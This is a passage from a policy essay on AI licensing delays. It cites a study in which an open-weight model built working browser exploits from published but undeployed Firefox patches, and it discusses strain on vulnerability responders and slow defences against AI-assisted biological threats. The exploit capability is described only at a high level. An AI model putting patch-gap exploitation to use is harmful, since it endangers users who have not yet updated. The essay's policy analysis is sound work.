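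Defenders also have to finish their repairs in time. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks by studying fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Publishing a repair can therefore help attackers until people install it. A browser can update itself in days, but a hospital may need months to replace a machine whose manufacturer no longer supports it.

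There may also be too few specialists to repair the software. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a surge in serious vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 and cites reports that emergency response teams were under strain. He regards the strain as a sign that the system is working, because more people are repairing software. But each extra month of delay allows fewer repairs when specialists are already fully occupied, so an authority that extends a delay should also help pay for the repairs.

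Some harms cannot be repaired quickly. If a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, defenders might need a new vaccine, better air filtration and larger stocks of protective equipment. These could take years, while a licence might delay similar models by only a few months. The delay would then be useful mainly if governments used it to prepare for such threats in general, or to restrict the physical materials an attacker would still need.
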